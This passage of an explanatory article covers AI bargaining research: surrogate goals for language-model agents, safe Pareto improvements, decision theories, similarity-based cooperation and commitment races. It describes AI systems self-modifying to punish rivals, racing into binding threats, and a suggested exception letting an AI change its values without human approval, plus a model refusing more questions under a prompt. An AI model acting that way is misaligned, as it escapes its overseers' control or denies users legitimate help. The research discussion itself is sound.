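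The Center on Long-Term Risk compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. It says the second algorithm in DiGiovanni and colleagues' paper has this flaw because it offers the fallback unconditionally, which does little to deter an opponent from bargaining harder. The obvious fix is to withdraw the fallback from any program that demands more because of it. The Center says this seems straightforward but has not been formally confirmed. It would also require each side to verify what the other's program would have done in different circumstances.

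It's also unclear what "the same demands" should mean. One standard requires a party to demand no more from a participating opponent than it would if that opponent had refused to take part. A stricter standard requires it to demand no more than it would if it had known from the beginning that the opponent would refuse. Suppose an agent demands 60% of a resource from every opponent, but would have demanded only 50% if it hadn't expected most of them to renegotiate. It meets the first standard but fails the second. Its higher demand also makes real conflict more likely whenever it meets an opponent that doesn't renegotiate. Researchers disagree about whether the stricter standard is necessary.

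Oesterheld has raised a more basic objection, which the agenda calls the justification gap. In the Demand Game, the new instructions are better for both countries than telling the representatives to play as usual, but this doesn't show that they are better than every other instruction. A parliament considering binding instructions might prefer to order its representative to demand the desert no matter what, and hope that the other side gives way. DiGiovanni and colleagues' approach partly answers the objection, because a party can add renegotiation to any program it was considering, including a very aggressive one.

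Their proofs still assume that the parties commit independently, but an AI system might announce an unconditional demand before its rival can propose a fallback. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced systems to use safe improvements by default, though it worries that they, or the people in charge of them, could rule this out with a hasty commitment. It plans to test whether current language models recommend such commitments. So far it has found, only informally, that most models reason poorly about safe improvements even when given plenty of background material.

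## Can threats against language-model agents be redirected to harmless targets?

Most of the safe improvements described so far require both parties to change how they play, but one party can adopt a *surrogate goal* without the other's agreement. That party gives its agent an extra goal that the party itself doesn't care about, in the hope that anyone who wants to threaten the agent will threaten that goal instead of something the party values.

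Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's research list *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* introduced the term in 2017. In its example, Alice wants money but cares more about staying alive, and Bob may threaten to kill her unless she pays. She therefore changes what she wants from U to U + V, where V is a strong wish that nobody ever make a platinum sphere 42.82 cm across. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead. Alice might still pay, but if she refuses and Bob carries out this threat, she survives.

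People can't easily change their goals like this, but a developer can choose an AI agent's goals. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a business dispute. Alice tells Bob's AI agent that she will spend $100 on advertising against Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob could build the agent to treat Alice burning $100 of her own money as exactly as bad as her spending $100 on the advertisements. Alice could then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of driving Bob out.

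Suppose leaving the market would cost Bob $300 and earn Alice $200, and the advertisements would cost Bob $500. The agent gives in to 60% of such threats, and Alice carries out her threat whenever it refuses.

| | Alice's average gain | Bob's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Alice threatens to advertise | 0.6 × 200 − 0.4 × 100 = 80 | 0.6 × 300 + 0.4 × 500 = 380 |
| Alice threatens to burn money | 0.6 × 200 − 0.4 × 100 = 80 | 0.6 × 300 = 180 |

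Alice does equally well either way, while Bob's average loss falls by $200. A surrogate goal removes the damage from failed threats but doesn't stop extortion, so Bob still loses the market 60% of the time.

### What makes a threatener switch

Alice will switch to the harmless threat only if it serves her as well as the harmful one, so carrying it out must cost her the same overall. If the advertisements would also bring her $40 worth of new customers, they cost her a net $60, and the equivalent threat is to burn $60. Baumann points out that other circumstances matter too. Making a platinum sphere is legal and murder isn't, and the price of platinum may change. A good surrogate should therefore become easier or harder to threaten whenever the original goal does.

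The agent must also respond to both threats in the same way. If it gave in to only 30% of threats to burn money, Alice would lose $10 on average by making them and would return to advertising. If it gave in to 80%, she would earn $140 on average and would have more reason to threaten Bob than before.

Finally, Alice has to believe all this, because she chooses her target based on what she thinks the agent cares about. If she thinks the surrogate goal is a trick, she will threaten to advertise. Baumann notes that Bob is then no worse off than he would be without the surrogate goal, provided his agent still responds to threats against the original goal as it did before.

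Even if all these conditions hold, Alice is only indifferent between the two threats. Bob could give her a reason to switch by making his agent slightly less willing to give in to threats of advertising. But a rival who overlooked the surrogate, perhaps through incompetence, would then be refused more often, and Bob would suffer more real damage. Oesterheld and colleagues tested the version with equal responses, partly because that version is harder to build.

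### Why not refuse every threat?

A policy of never giving in is better for Bob if Alice believes it, because she then has no reason to threaten him and he loses nothing. If she makes a threat anyway and carries it out, he loses $500. Baumann also worries that threateners might punish agents for adopting such a policy, to discourage others from adopting it. They would target something the agent's principal really cares about, because that could deter the principal from adopting the policy.

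A surrogate goal gives Alice no such reason to retaliate, because it leaves her as well off as before. Oesterheld and colleagues add that Bob doesn't have to work out how strong his bargaining position is. If he instead paid Alice to leave him alone, he would have to estimate what she could otherwise extract from him.

Baumann doesn't consider the case against refusal conclusive and suggests that an agent could both refuse threats and adopt a surrogate goal. Adopting the surrogate first would be safer, because any punishment for refusing threats would then also fall on the surrogate.

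### Four ways to give a language model a surrogate goal

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could treat a threat to burn money like an ordinary threat. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, then reviewed each one twice by hand and corrected most. In one scenario, a fraudulent company called ScamCo demands that David, a restaurant owner, buy a listing in its directory. In the ordinary version, ScamCo threatens to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the amount of money that spreading the rumours would cost. Every scenario also has a pointless version, with a threat such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas.

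The paper compares four methods:

- **Prompting.** The model receives an explanation of surrogate goals, an instruction to adopt one, and examples of which texts contain a surrogate threat.
- **Fine-tuning.** The researchers train the model further on examples in which the response to a surrogate threat matches its usual response to the ordinary threat.
- **Three steps.** One prompt asks whether the scenario contains a threat to burn money. If it does, a second prompt asks the model to rewrite it as an ordinary threat. A third prompt asks for a decision on the rewritten text.
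- **Three steps with a trained translator.** This is the same procedure, with a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

In the three-step method, each prompt starts a fresh conversation. The model that makes the decision therefore receives only an ordinary threat and can't reason that burning money would do its user no harm. If the first two steps work perfectly, the agent will respond to a threat to burn money with the same probability as to an ordinary threat.

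In early trials, some models never gave in to threats, which would have made the task trivial, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as much as to real ones. The researchers therefore told the models always to give in to highly effective threats and never to ineffective ones. So the experiment tests whether a model can respond the same way to two kinds of threat, but it doesn't show how models respond to threats without these instructions.

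The coaching may also have put the simple prompt at a disadvantage. One of the coaching's examples of a threat to ignore is a threat to waste resources on useless actions, which is very close to burning money. This advice conflicted with the surrogate goal, and a model using the simple prompt had to follow both, although the prompt said that the surrogate goal took priority. In the three-step method, the model making the decision did not have to handle this conflict.

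### Measuring whether the responses match

The researchers sampled 20 responses to each threat to estimate how often the model gave in. For every scenario, they wanted to know

(probability of giving in to the surrogate threat with the method − probability of giving in to the ordinary threat without it)²

and they averaged this over the scenarios. Squaring prevents errors in opposite directions from cancelling out. An agent that is too stubborn with ScamCo and too compliant with someone else gets a poor score for both.

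Small samples make this figure too high, because two sets of 20 responses will usually differ by chance even if the underlying probabilities are equal. The researchers therefore subtracted an estimate of the chance variation in each set. Suppose a model gives in to the ordinary threat 8 times out of 20 and to the surrogate threat 5 times out of 20. The squared difference is (0.40 − 0.25)² = 0.0225. The correction is

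(0.40 × 0.60)/19 + (0.25 × 0.75)/19 = 0.0225

so the estimate is zero, because chance alone would explain a gap of this size. If the model gives in 6 times out of 20 in both cases, the estimate is about −0.022. A true squared difference can't be negative, but the corrected estimates are right on average, which is why the researchers average them over many scenarios.

### Results

Fine-tuning matched the ordinary responses most closely, the three-step method came a close second, and the simple prompt did much worse. The ranking was the same for all the models tested. A true average of 0.001 on this measure would mean that the probability of giving in typically changed by about 3 percentage points. The three-step result for GPT-3.5 is unreliable because the model often refused to rewrite threats, which left usable responses for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

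Fine-tuning and the three-step method also left responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged, and neither generally made models more likely to give in to pointless ones. The simple prompt changed responses to ordinary threats considerably, and its effect on pointless threats varied between models.

A further test checked whether the models would try to save money from burning when nobody was making a threat. An agent that took its surrogate goal too literally might campaign against an artist who burns banknotes as a protest. The researchers used GPT-4 to write 1,216 scenarios without threats, including 266 in which someone plans to burn money and 950 in which it might burn by accident. They compared how likely each model was to prevent the burning with and without the surrogate goal. The approximate changes in probability were:

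| Method | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|
| Three steps | at most 1–5 percentage points, depending on the model |
| Simple prompt, reasoning before answering | slightly over 5 points |
| Fine-tuned model with the simple prompt | about 9 points |
| Simple prompt, answering directly | over 10 points |

Oesterheld and colleagues think that a change of more than 10 points would be unacceptable in most situations. They favour the three-step method overall because it closely matches fine-tuning on the main task and has fewer side effects. If the first step finds no threat to burn money, the model receives the original text and responds as usual.

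The researchers also gave the models standard tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and truthfulness. The three-step method and fine-tuning had little or no effect on the scores. With the simple prompt, Claude 3 Opus scored much lower on tests of ability, apparently because it refused more questions. The scores of GPT-4, a similarly capable model, did not fall in this way. But with that prompt, GPT-4 refused far more often when asked whether it agreed with statements about matters such as power and manipulation.

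The paper appeared in April 2026 but used much older models. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 in April 2024, and the version of GPT-4 that wrote the scenarios dates from November 2023. Newer models follow complicated instructions better, so a simple prompt might now be enough. They might also be more likely to notice that a surrogate threat is harmless and refuse to give in.

Nobody appears to have published a replication on newer models. The closest follow-up, *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026), is a guide to early tests of whether models understand safe Pareto improvements and avoid commitments that would rule them out. Those tests don't measure whether a model responds the same way to two kinds of threat.

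The experiment also made translation easy. The ScamCo scenario includes the rumours and their cost before ScamCo makes any threat, so the model doesn't have to infer what ScamCo would otherwise have done. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that real cases can be less clear. An ordinary threat might involve a third party that the surrogate leaves out. If David could answer the rumours with an advertising campaign, it isn't obvious what he should do when ScamCo threatens to burn money. The researchers suggest measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat. That would also test how threateners behave, which this experiment didn't do because its threats were fixed text rather than chosen by an agent.

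### Threateners may still choose the original goal

Alice may know things that make the original goal a better target than the surrogate. If a friend at an agency would run her $100 campaign for $60, threatening to advertise is worth 0.6 × 200 − 0.4 × 60 = 96 to her, compared with 80 for threatening to burn $100. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* suggests making the surrogate more attractive to threaten, but this weakens Bob's bargaining position.

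*Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) works out this trade-off mathematically. In its model, the surrogate's advantage over the original goal as a target varies from case to case. It follows a normal distribution with an average of µ and a variance of 2. The threatener chooses the surrogate whenever the advantage is positive, and the loss of bargaining power is proportional to

µ × [erf(µ/2) + 1]/2 + e^(−µ²/4)/√π

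where erf is the error function, a standard function for calculating normal probabilities. If µ is 0, half the threats go to the surrogate and the expression is about 0.56. If µ is 2, about 92% go to the surrogate, but the expression rises to about 2.05. The agent therefore can't redirect most threats while keeping the loss as small as it likes. Without private information, a tiny concession would be enough.

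A similar concession can make up for doubts about whether the surrogate goal is real. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) proposes that an agent respond to a surrogate threat as it would to an ordinary threat that costs the threatener somewhat more. Suppose Bob's agent treats $50 burned like $100 spent on advertisements. Threatening to burn money is then worth 0.6 × 200 − 0.4 × 50 = 100 dollars to Alice if the goal is real, and −50 dollars if it is fake and the agent always refuses. She prefers this to threatening to advertise if she thinks the chance that the goal is fake is below about 13%. But if she has no doubts, threatening Bob is now worth $100 to her instead of $80.

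Alice could also threaten both goals at once. The surrogate shouldn't overlap with the original goal, or a single act could harm both. Baumann also recommends a surrogate with no upper limit on how bad it can get, such as a sphere that gets worse as it gets bigger. A threatener who wants to escalate can then threaten to make a bigger sphere instead of adding a death threat.

The problem gets harder when several people care about the same thing. If Alice's relatives also want her to live, a threat to kill her puts pressure on the whole family. If each relative adopts a different surrogate, no single harmless threat puts pressure on all of them, so a threatener may prefer to threaten Alice's life. The family would have to coordinate its surrogates, and Baumann has no clear solution for coordinating those of unrelated agents.

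### Keeping the surrogate goal inactive

Baumann suggests choosing a surrogate goal about something that almost never happens, or making the goal *dormant*, so that it matters only when someone makes a threat. Both are meant to stop the agent from pursuing the goal at other times. The three-step method is close to a dormant goal, and its small side effects suggest that the dormant approach works at least in simple cases.

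A dormant goal depends on recognising threats, and Baumann warns that threats are hard to tell from ordinary trade. In one of the examples that Oesterheld and colleagues gave their translator, a bestselling author wants the publisher to spend more on promotion. Instead of threatening to leave, which would cost the author $500,000, the author threatens to burn that amount. But if the author had a better offer from another publisher, leaving would be a gain, and the publisher would be facing ordinary competition. The author would then have no reason to burn money instead.

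### Making the goal believable

The less an agent pursues its surrogate goal, the less evidence it gives that the goal is real. Alice's daily precautions show that she wants to live, but people never see her do anything about platinum spheres. She could spend resources on preventing them, but keeping the goal dormant avoids that waste.

Baumann suggests other ways to make the goal visible. Developers could give an AI system a surrogate goal from the start and make its goals transparent to everyone, or a threatener could run an accurate simulation of the agent. The three-step method might make the goal a little easier to see, because outsiders could read the short program that connects the prompts, though they couldn't read the neural network inside it.

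Threateners would also have to know that Bob wouldn't overrule his agent. Once Alice threatens to burn her money, Bob would want to step in and refuse, since the fire wouldn't hurt him. If Alice expects this, she will go back to threatening his business. Bob therefore has to give up control over the response before he receives any threat.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who independently considered a similar idea, argued that it fails because an agent wouldn't want to keep a surrogate goal. An agent that really cares about platinum spheres would want to protect them from threats, either by adopting another surrogate or by removing the goal. Baumann replies that the agent could commit to keeping its goals, for instance by valuing them for their own sake, but admits that this may not be a satisfactory solution.

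DiGiovanni points out that the moral hazard described earlier also makes timing important. An agent that already has a surrogate goal cares about surrogate threats, so it has a reason not to provoke them with excessive demands. A principal that fixes its demands first and adds the surrogate goal later has no such reason. Surrogate goals may therefore work only if the agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments.

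A developer might sensibly forbid its AI system to change its values without human approval. But if the system couldn't reach a human during a conflict, this rule could prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal in time. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for such cases.

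## What does decision theory add when agents reason alike or commit early?

Two companies that each want the best negotiating agent may buy the same one. Their agents will often reach the same conclusion from the same facts because they share a model. Game theory normally treats the players' choices as independent, which is more plausible for two people than for two copies of a program. Decision theorists, who study what it is rational to choose given one's goals and beliefs, have long disagreed about what to do when the choices are linked.

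### The Prisoner's Dilemma against a near-copy

Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine an AI system that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma once, without communicating, against an agent trained with the same algorithm on similar data. The opponent will probably make the same choice as the system, so each probably gets −1 if the system cooperates and −2 if it defects. That is a reason to cooperate. But the system's choice has no effect on its opponent's, and defecting gives the system one more point whatever the opponent does, which is a reason to defect.

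The same conflict arises in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the version in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026), an agent receives box 1 and can also take box 2, which contains a small sum. A highly accurate predictor has already put a large sum in box 1 if it predicted that the agent would leave box 2, and nothing otherwise. Taking both boxes always yields the small sum on top of whatever is in box 1, yet agents that take both nearly always find box 1 empty. Steven Brams in 1975 and David Lewis in 1979 pointed out that this closely resembles a Prisoner's Dilemma against a similar opponent. The opponent's cooperation corresponds to the large sum, worth 2 points with our payoffs, and the agent's own defection corresponds to taking the small sum, worth 1.

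### Causal, evidential and functional decision theory

Under *causal decision theory*, an agent compares what each option would cause, so it defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma and takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The best argument for defecting is that a friend who could see the opponent's choice would advise it whatever that choice was. It seems odd to cooperate when you already know that a better-informed friend would advise against it.

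Under *evidential decision theory*, an agent judges each option by how well it should expect to do given that it chooses that option. Cooperating is good evidence that a near-copy cooperates, so the agent cooperates. The best argument for the theory is that evidential agents get −1 each when they meet their own copies, while causal agents get −2 each when they meet theirs. Causal theorists reply that each evidential agent would have done even better by defecting.

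A standard objection to the evidential theory is the Smoking Lesion. Suppose that smoking is harmless, but a hidden condition causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. An evidential agent might give up smoking because smoking would be evidence that it has the condition, although quitting wouldn't protect it from cancer. Defenders answer that the agent can notice its desire to smoke before it chooses, so the choice provides no further evidence.

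Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed *functional decision theory*, under which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of the computation that produces its decision, wherever that computation runs. In a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself, the agent cooperates because the copy runs the same computation. In the smoking problem, the hidden condition that causes both smoking and cancer doesn't run that computation, so the agent smokes. The best case for the theory is Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver who is good at predicting people finds a traveller stranded in the desert and offers a lift only to someone who will pay on reaching town. By then the traveller has already been rescued, so paying can't cause the rescue or provide new evidence of it. Causal and ordinary evidential agents therefore wouldn't pay, and the driver leaves them in the desert. A functional agent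 pays and gets the lift. The main difficulty is deciding when two different programs run the same computation, and what would follow if that computation had a different output.

None of these theories includes a method for training an agent to follow it. Conitzer and Oesterheld cite work in which a common type of reinforcement learning produced behaviour closer to the causal theory, and other work on learning methods that lead to evidential behaviour.

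### How alike is alike enough?

Suppose an evidential agent thinks its opponent will make the same choice with probability *m*, whichever choice that is. Its expected payoffs are:

cooperate: *m* × (−1) + (1 − *m*) × (−3) = −3 + 2*m*

defect: *m* × (−2) + (1 − *m*) × 0 = −2*m*

Cooperating is better when −3 + 2*m* is greater than −2*m*, or when *m* is above 3/4. If *m* is 0.9, cooperating yields −1.2 and defecting yields −1.8. If *m* is 0.6, cooperating yields −1.8 and defecting yields −1.2.

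Whether an agent should cooperate depends on how much more likely its opponent is to cooperate when the agent does, not just on how often the two agree. A habitual defector always matches an opponent that always defects, but it would gain nothing by cooperating. The agent gives up 1 point by cooperating and gains 2 if its opponent cooperates, so the opponent's probability of cooperating has to rise by more than 50 percentage points. When *m* is 3/4, it rises by exactly 50 points, from 25% to 75%.

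In the early 1980s, Douglas Hofstadter took this reasoning to its limit and called it *superrationality*. If all the players are perfectly rational, face the same problem and know this about each other, they can expect to reach the same answer. They need to compare only the outcomes in which everyone does the same thing, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma the best of those is mutual cooperation. In Chicken, if both drivers go straight with probability *p*, their wins and losses against each other cancel out and each averages −10*p*², so both should always swerve.

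*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) develops a theory that covers the cases between independent players and exact copies. A player who considers switching strategies assumes that the other player will make the same switch with probability *b* and otherwise stay put. Two players using the same strategy are in a *similarity equilibrium* if, on that assumption, neither expects to gain by switching. This is ordinary Nash equilibrium when *b* is 0, and when *b* is 1 it requires the strategy that is best for the players if both use it.

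In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who defects from mutual cooperation expects a payoff of −2*b* instead of −1, so mutual cooperation is stable if *b* is at least ½. If *b* is above ½, mutual defection is no longer stable. The threshold of ½ is consistent with the earlier threshold of 3/4, because both require the opponent to be 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate when the player cooperates.

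The earlier quality game, in which two almost perfectly aligned agents undercut each other down to zero, is a version of the Traveler's Dilemma. Kundu and colleagues find that full cooperation is the only similarity equilibrium in that dilemma when *b* is above 2/3. For example, suppose both agents provide quality 6 and get 8 each. An agent that moves up to 7 gets 9 if its partner follows and 6 if it doesn't, so it expects 6 + 3*b*, which is more than 8 when *b* is above 2/3.

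The general guarantee is weaker for larger groups. With *n* players, Kundu and colleagues prove that a similarity equilibrium falls short of the best common strategy by at most a fraction 1 − *b*^(*n*−1) of a player's payoff range. If *b* is 0.9, this limit is 10% for two players but about 61% for ten. Some games also have no similarity equilibrium for values of *b* between 0 and 1.

A causal decision theorist can reject all of this. If the two choices are merely correlated, defecting still earns one more point.

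### Agents that see only how alike they are

Companies can avoid this dispute by accounting for the link between their agents when choosing policies. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022) studies a game in which two principals each submit a policy. Before acting, each policy receives only one piece of information about its opponent, a number that measures how different the two policies are. A trusted mediator could provide the number, or the agents might be able to tell that the same code generated both of them. Either would require less transparency than letting programs read each other's source code.

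In the simplest case, each principal submits a threshold. Each agent then receives a reported difference, which is the gap between the two thresholds plus noise drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, separately for each agent. The agent cooperates if the reported difference is no higher than its principal's threshold. If both principals submit 1, both agents always cooperate.

Suppose a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 3, and one principal lowers its agent's threshold to 0.8. The gap between the two agents' thresholds is now 0.2, so this agent cooperates only if the noise is 0.6 or less. It defects 40% of the time, which gains its principal 0.4 points on average. But the opponent now cooperates only if the noise is 0.8 or less, so the opponent defects 20% of the time, and the first principal loses 0.6 points on average. The principal loses overall because it can't make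 its agent less cooperative without also making it less similar to its opponent.

With our usual payoffs, where cooperating gives the other player 2 points, the gain and the loss are equal, so thresholds of 1 are still an equilibrium, but only just. If the noise follows a bell curve, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues' results imply that two agents with these payoffs cooperate at most half the time in equilibrium. Always defecting remains an equilibrium.

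They also prove a folk theorem, which shows that with the right measure of difference, principals can sustain the same outcomes as when programs read each other's code. Some of these outcomes are lopsided. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, one agent might always cooperate while the other cooperates only two thirds of the time. But the measure that supports this is strange, because two copies of the same policy can count as different under it.

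More natural measures of similarity lead to fairer results. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues show that if the measure treats both players alike, no policy looks more similar to a given policy than its own copy does, and one further technical condition holds, then any equilibrium gives both players equal payoffs unless another equilibrium is better for both. If one player got less, it could do better by submitting a copy of the other's policy. This removes much of the problem of choosing among equilibria, but the proof covers only symmetric games in which each action adds a fixed amount to each player's payoff, whatever the other player does. This includes the Prisoner's Dilemma but excludes Bach or Stravinsky and Chicken.

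To see whether agents could learn this kind of cooperation, the researchers built a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a neural network has to learn a complicated function to cooperate. Each player gets −1 if both fully cooperate and −5 if both fully defect. The networks took turns learning to respond to each other. In 26 runs without preparation, they generally ended up defecting, and the average payoff was about −5.26.

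In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network separately to do well against both a copy of itself and randomly generated opponents. The networks learned to cooperate when the reported difference was low and to defect more as it rose. The networks then trained against each other, and 26 of the 28 pairs remained partly cooperative. The average payoff over all 28 runs was −2.77, and the two players' payoffs typically differed by about 0.04.

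The networks cooperated almost fully when they first met, then quickly lost some of that cooperation as they kept learning. The researchers also warn that practising against random opponents may not prepare a network for an opponent that has learned to exploit it. The reported results come from pairs that had already trained together, so we can't tell from them how well finished agents from separate companies would cooperate.

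### When one agent can simulate another

An agent might run a copy of its opponent to see what it does, instead of estimating how alike the two are. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analyses games in which only one player can simulate the other, and must give up some payoff to do so.

In the paper's main example, Alice has $100,000 and could let an AI system from a company called Bobble invest it. If the system is honest, Alice and Bobble share a profit of $50,000. If it cheats, Bobble takes all $150,000. Without simulation, Alice expects to be cheated and keeps her money in the bank. Bobble then shares enough of its code for her to simulate the system, at a cost of $7,000, and find out whether it will cheat.

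If Alice always paid for a simulation, Bobble would never cheat and she would be wasting her money, but if she never paid, it would always cheat. In the equilibrium where they do business, Bobble cheats 7% of the time, and Alice simulates it five times in six and otherwise trusts it without checking. Trusting it without checking costs her an average of 0.07 × $100,000 = $7,000, the same as a simulation. Compared with no deal, Bobble gains $25,000 on average whether it is honest or cheats, since cheating earns $150,000 one time in six. Alice gains $16,250 on average.

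If the simulation cost only $1,000, Alice would still use it five times in six, but Bobble would cheat only 1% of the time. Cheaper simulation therefore makes Bobble more honest without making Alice check more often. But in another equilibrium, Bobble usually cheats and Alice walks away without simulating.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that when lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation, simulation that uses few enough resources creates an equilibrium that is better for both players. In other games, simulation can hurt both players. Suppose two partners could start a profitable business, and one of them would keep the money in a password-protected account. If the other could simulate that partner choosing the password, they could steal the money, so the partner with the account would refuse to start the business.

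In Chicken, simulation helps the player being simulated. If one driver always finds out in advance what the other will do and responds in its own interest, the other can safely go straight. The drivers don't crash, but the one with more information has to swerve. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, the row company would get 2 if its agent always simulated the column company's agent and 4 if the roles were reversed. Each company would rather have its agent simulated, so they could end up disagreeing about which agent should simulate the other.

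### What counts as the same choice?

Similarity helps in the Prisoner's Dilemma because the best outcome for both players is for them to do the same thing. In Bach or Stravinsky, "the same thing" could mean that both players go to the same concert or that each insists on their own favourite.

In the symmetric version, where the two deals are worth (3, 2) and (2, 3), the players are in mirror-image situations. An agent that insists on its favourite should therefore expect its copy to insist too, and they will fail to coordinate. They also fail if both give way. Without a shared coin, two agents that reason alike do best if each independently insists half the time. They then coordinate half the time and average 1.25 each, barely more than the 1.2 they would get in the ordinary equilibrium where both randomise.

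Asymmetric games don't have this mirror image. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues say that similarity is especially hard to define in them, and Kundu and colleagues define their equilibrium only for symmetric games. Suppose both companies use the same model in asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, where B is worth (4, 1) and S is worth (2, 2). If the row company's agent chooses B because it creates the most value, its copy will choose B for the same reason. But if it chooses B because B is best for its own principal, its copy will choose S, and both companies get nothing. The agents reason alike in both cases, so before they can use their similarity, they have to agree on which description of the choice they share, such as "create the most value", "split the value equally" or "do what is best for my principal", and this brings back the disagreement over welfare functions.

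An agent could choose as if it didn't know which company it served. It would then treat the two roles as equally likely, so B would be worth 2.5 on average and S would be worth 2, and both copies would choose B. But the column company gets 1 from B and 2 from S, so it has a reason to instruct its agent to reason differently. The two agents would then no longer be copies. Kundu and colleagues note that an exact copy of a language-model agent needs the same base model, numerical precision, surrounding software and prompt.

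### Commitment races

In Chicken, a driver who commits to going straight wins if the other driver learns of this before making the same commitment, so both have a reason to commit early. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) calls this a commitment race and argues that advanced AI systems could end up in one.

Kokotajlo describes agents that care only about the consequences of their actions as both bullies and cowards. They make threats when they expect the victim to give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves unless their reputation matters enough. Whichever agent commits first can therefore control the other. An agent counts as second if it learns about its rival's commitment before making its own, regardless of clock time.

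In Chicken, whether a driver should commit early to going straight depends on the probability *c* that the other driver is also committing, if neither can see what the other is doing. A driver who commits gets −10 if the other has committed too and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 − 11*c*. Suppose a driver who waits gets −1 if the other has committed, and both swerve and get 0 if neither has. Waiting then averages −*c*. Committing is better whenever *c* is below 10%, so if both drivers put the chance at 5%, both commit and they crash.

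In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Many years later they meet and are locked into a war.

One objection is that a capable system would see this coming and choose a better commitment. Kokotajlo replies that the race pushes agents to commit before they have thought enough to find one. They would all benefit from learning more first, but each gains by moving sooner. Another objection is that people rarely make devastating threats and carry them out. Kokotajlo answers that software can bind itself more easily than a person can, that others may find its commitments easier to believe, and that concern for reputation may restrain it less. Kokotajlo doesn't claim that disaster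 is the default outcome and isn't certain that the problem is a big one.

### Updatelessness and commitments that can change

An agent can also act as if it had made commitments without announcing any. Under *updateless decision theory*, a close relative of functional decision theory, an agent follows the policy that would have looked best before it learned about its situation, even if another action looks better given what it now knows. An updateless hitchhiker pays the driver, and an updateless agent may refuse to give in to a threat because a policy of refusing would have discouraged anyone from making it.

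Being updateless seems to solve the coward's problem in Chicken, since an updateless driver can keep going straight after seeing the other throw out the steering wheel. But Kokotajlo points out that becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so agents may race to do that too.

The result also depends on the agent's prior, so the prior selection problem arises here too. Suppose two updateless drivers both start out believing that 95% of opponents give way to a driver who never swerves. Both adopt a policy of never swerving, and they crash. Seeing the other driver coming doesn't help, because an updateless agent doesn't change its policy when it learns something its prior already allowed for.

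In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin address a related problem, which is that an agent with limited time to think may make a commitment before it has conceived of some relevant possibility. They propose that when an agent becomes aware of a new possibility, it should revise its prior to include it and then reconsider its commitments from that revised prior. If one of the systems in Kokotajlo's example had never thought of the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and then discovered it, the system could work out what it would have committed to if it had known from the beginning that reasonable agents might use that standard.

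Critics question whether an agent can reconstruct the prior it "should" have had, because it already knows how things turned out and may not be able to set that knowledge aside. Revisable commitments also deter rivals less, because a rival could look for a new argument that gets the agent to back down. Open-mindedness doesn't help two agents that were aware of every possibility but assigned different probabilities to them.

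Another proposal is a mandatory delay before any commitment becomes binding. At the end of the delay, each agent could confirm or withdraw its commitment depending on what the others had decided. This would give two drivers who had both committed to going straight a chance to notice and back out. But they could still race to commit to how they will respond at the end of the delay, and everyone would have to accept the delay.

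A forum post from April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, argued that a superintelligent system could resist pressure from a rival by not simulating that rival before committing. Within days the author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The author now claims only that the method could stop a small overlap between two sides' demands from escalating into disaster. The safe Pareto improvements described earlier have a similar purpose.

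### How language models reason about these problems

In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and others introduced a dataset of questions about Newcomb-like problems, in which an agent's choice is evidence about what similar agents or predictors do. DTBench, a current benchmark of this kind, contains 537 multiple-choice questions, most written by Oesterheld. According to Epoch AI, 407 questions test capability and have objectively correct answers, such as questions about what a given theory recommends. The other 130 are about attitudes, such as whether the model itself would take one box or two.

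More capable models tend to lean further towards evidential decision theory. Kundu and colleagues credit Oesterheld and others with first establishing this trend and quote Anthropic's 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, which found it again. It isn't clear why. Models may be reasoning better, or they may have learned the view from online forums where it is popular.

The attitude scores also need careful reading. Emery Cooper looked at the questions on which Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with the evidential answer. Excluding some ambiguous ones, there were 17, and evidential and functional decision theory recommend the same thing on 13 of them. Cooper had set aside another 16 questions because they test more than the model's preferred theory. One asks whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer that her program will learn to behave more like a causal agent than an evidential one. Opus 4.7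 always said no, which counts as a "causal" answer, but a model could easily say no without favouring the causal theory.

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose functional decision theory 100 times out of 100 when asked directly. It also reports that Kimi K2.6 was 3.4 times as likely to call causal decision theory correct after reinforcement learning in Prisoner's Dilemmas against a twin. A developer who trains agents on games could therefore unintentionally change how the agents reason about their copies.

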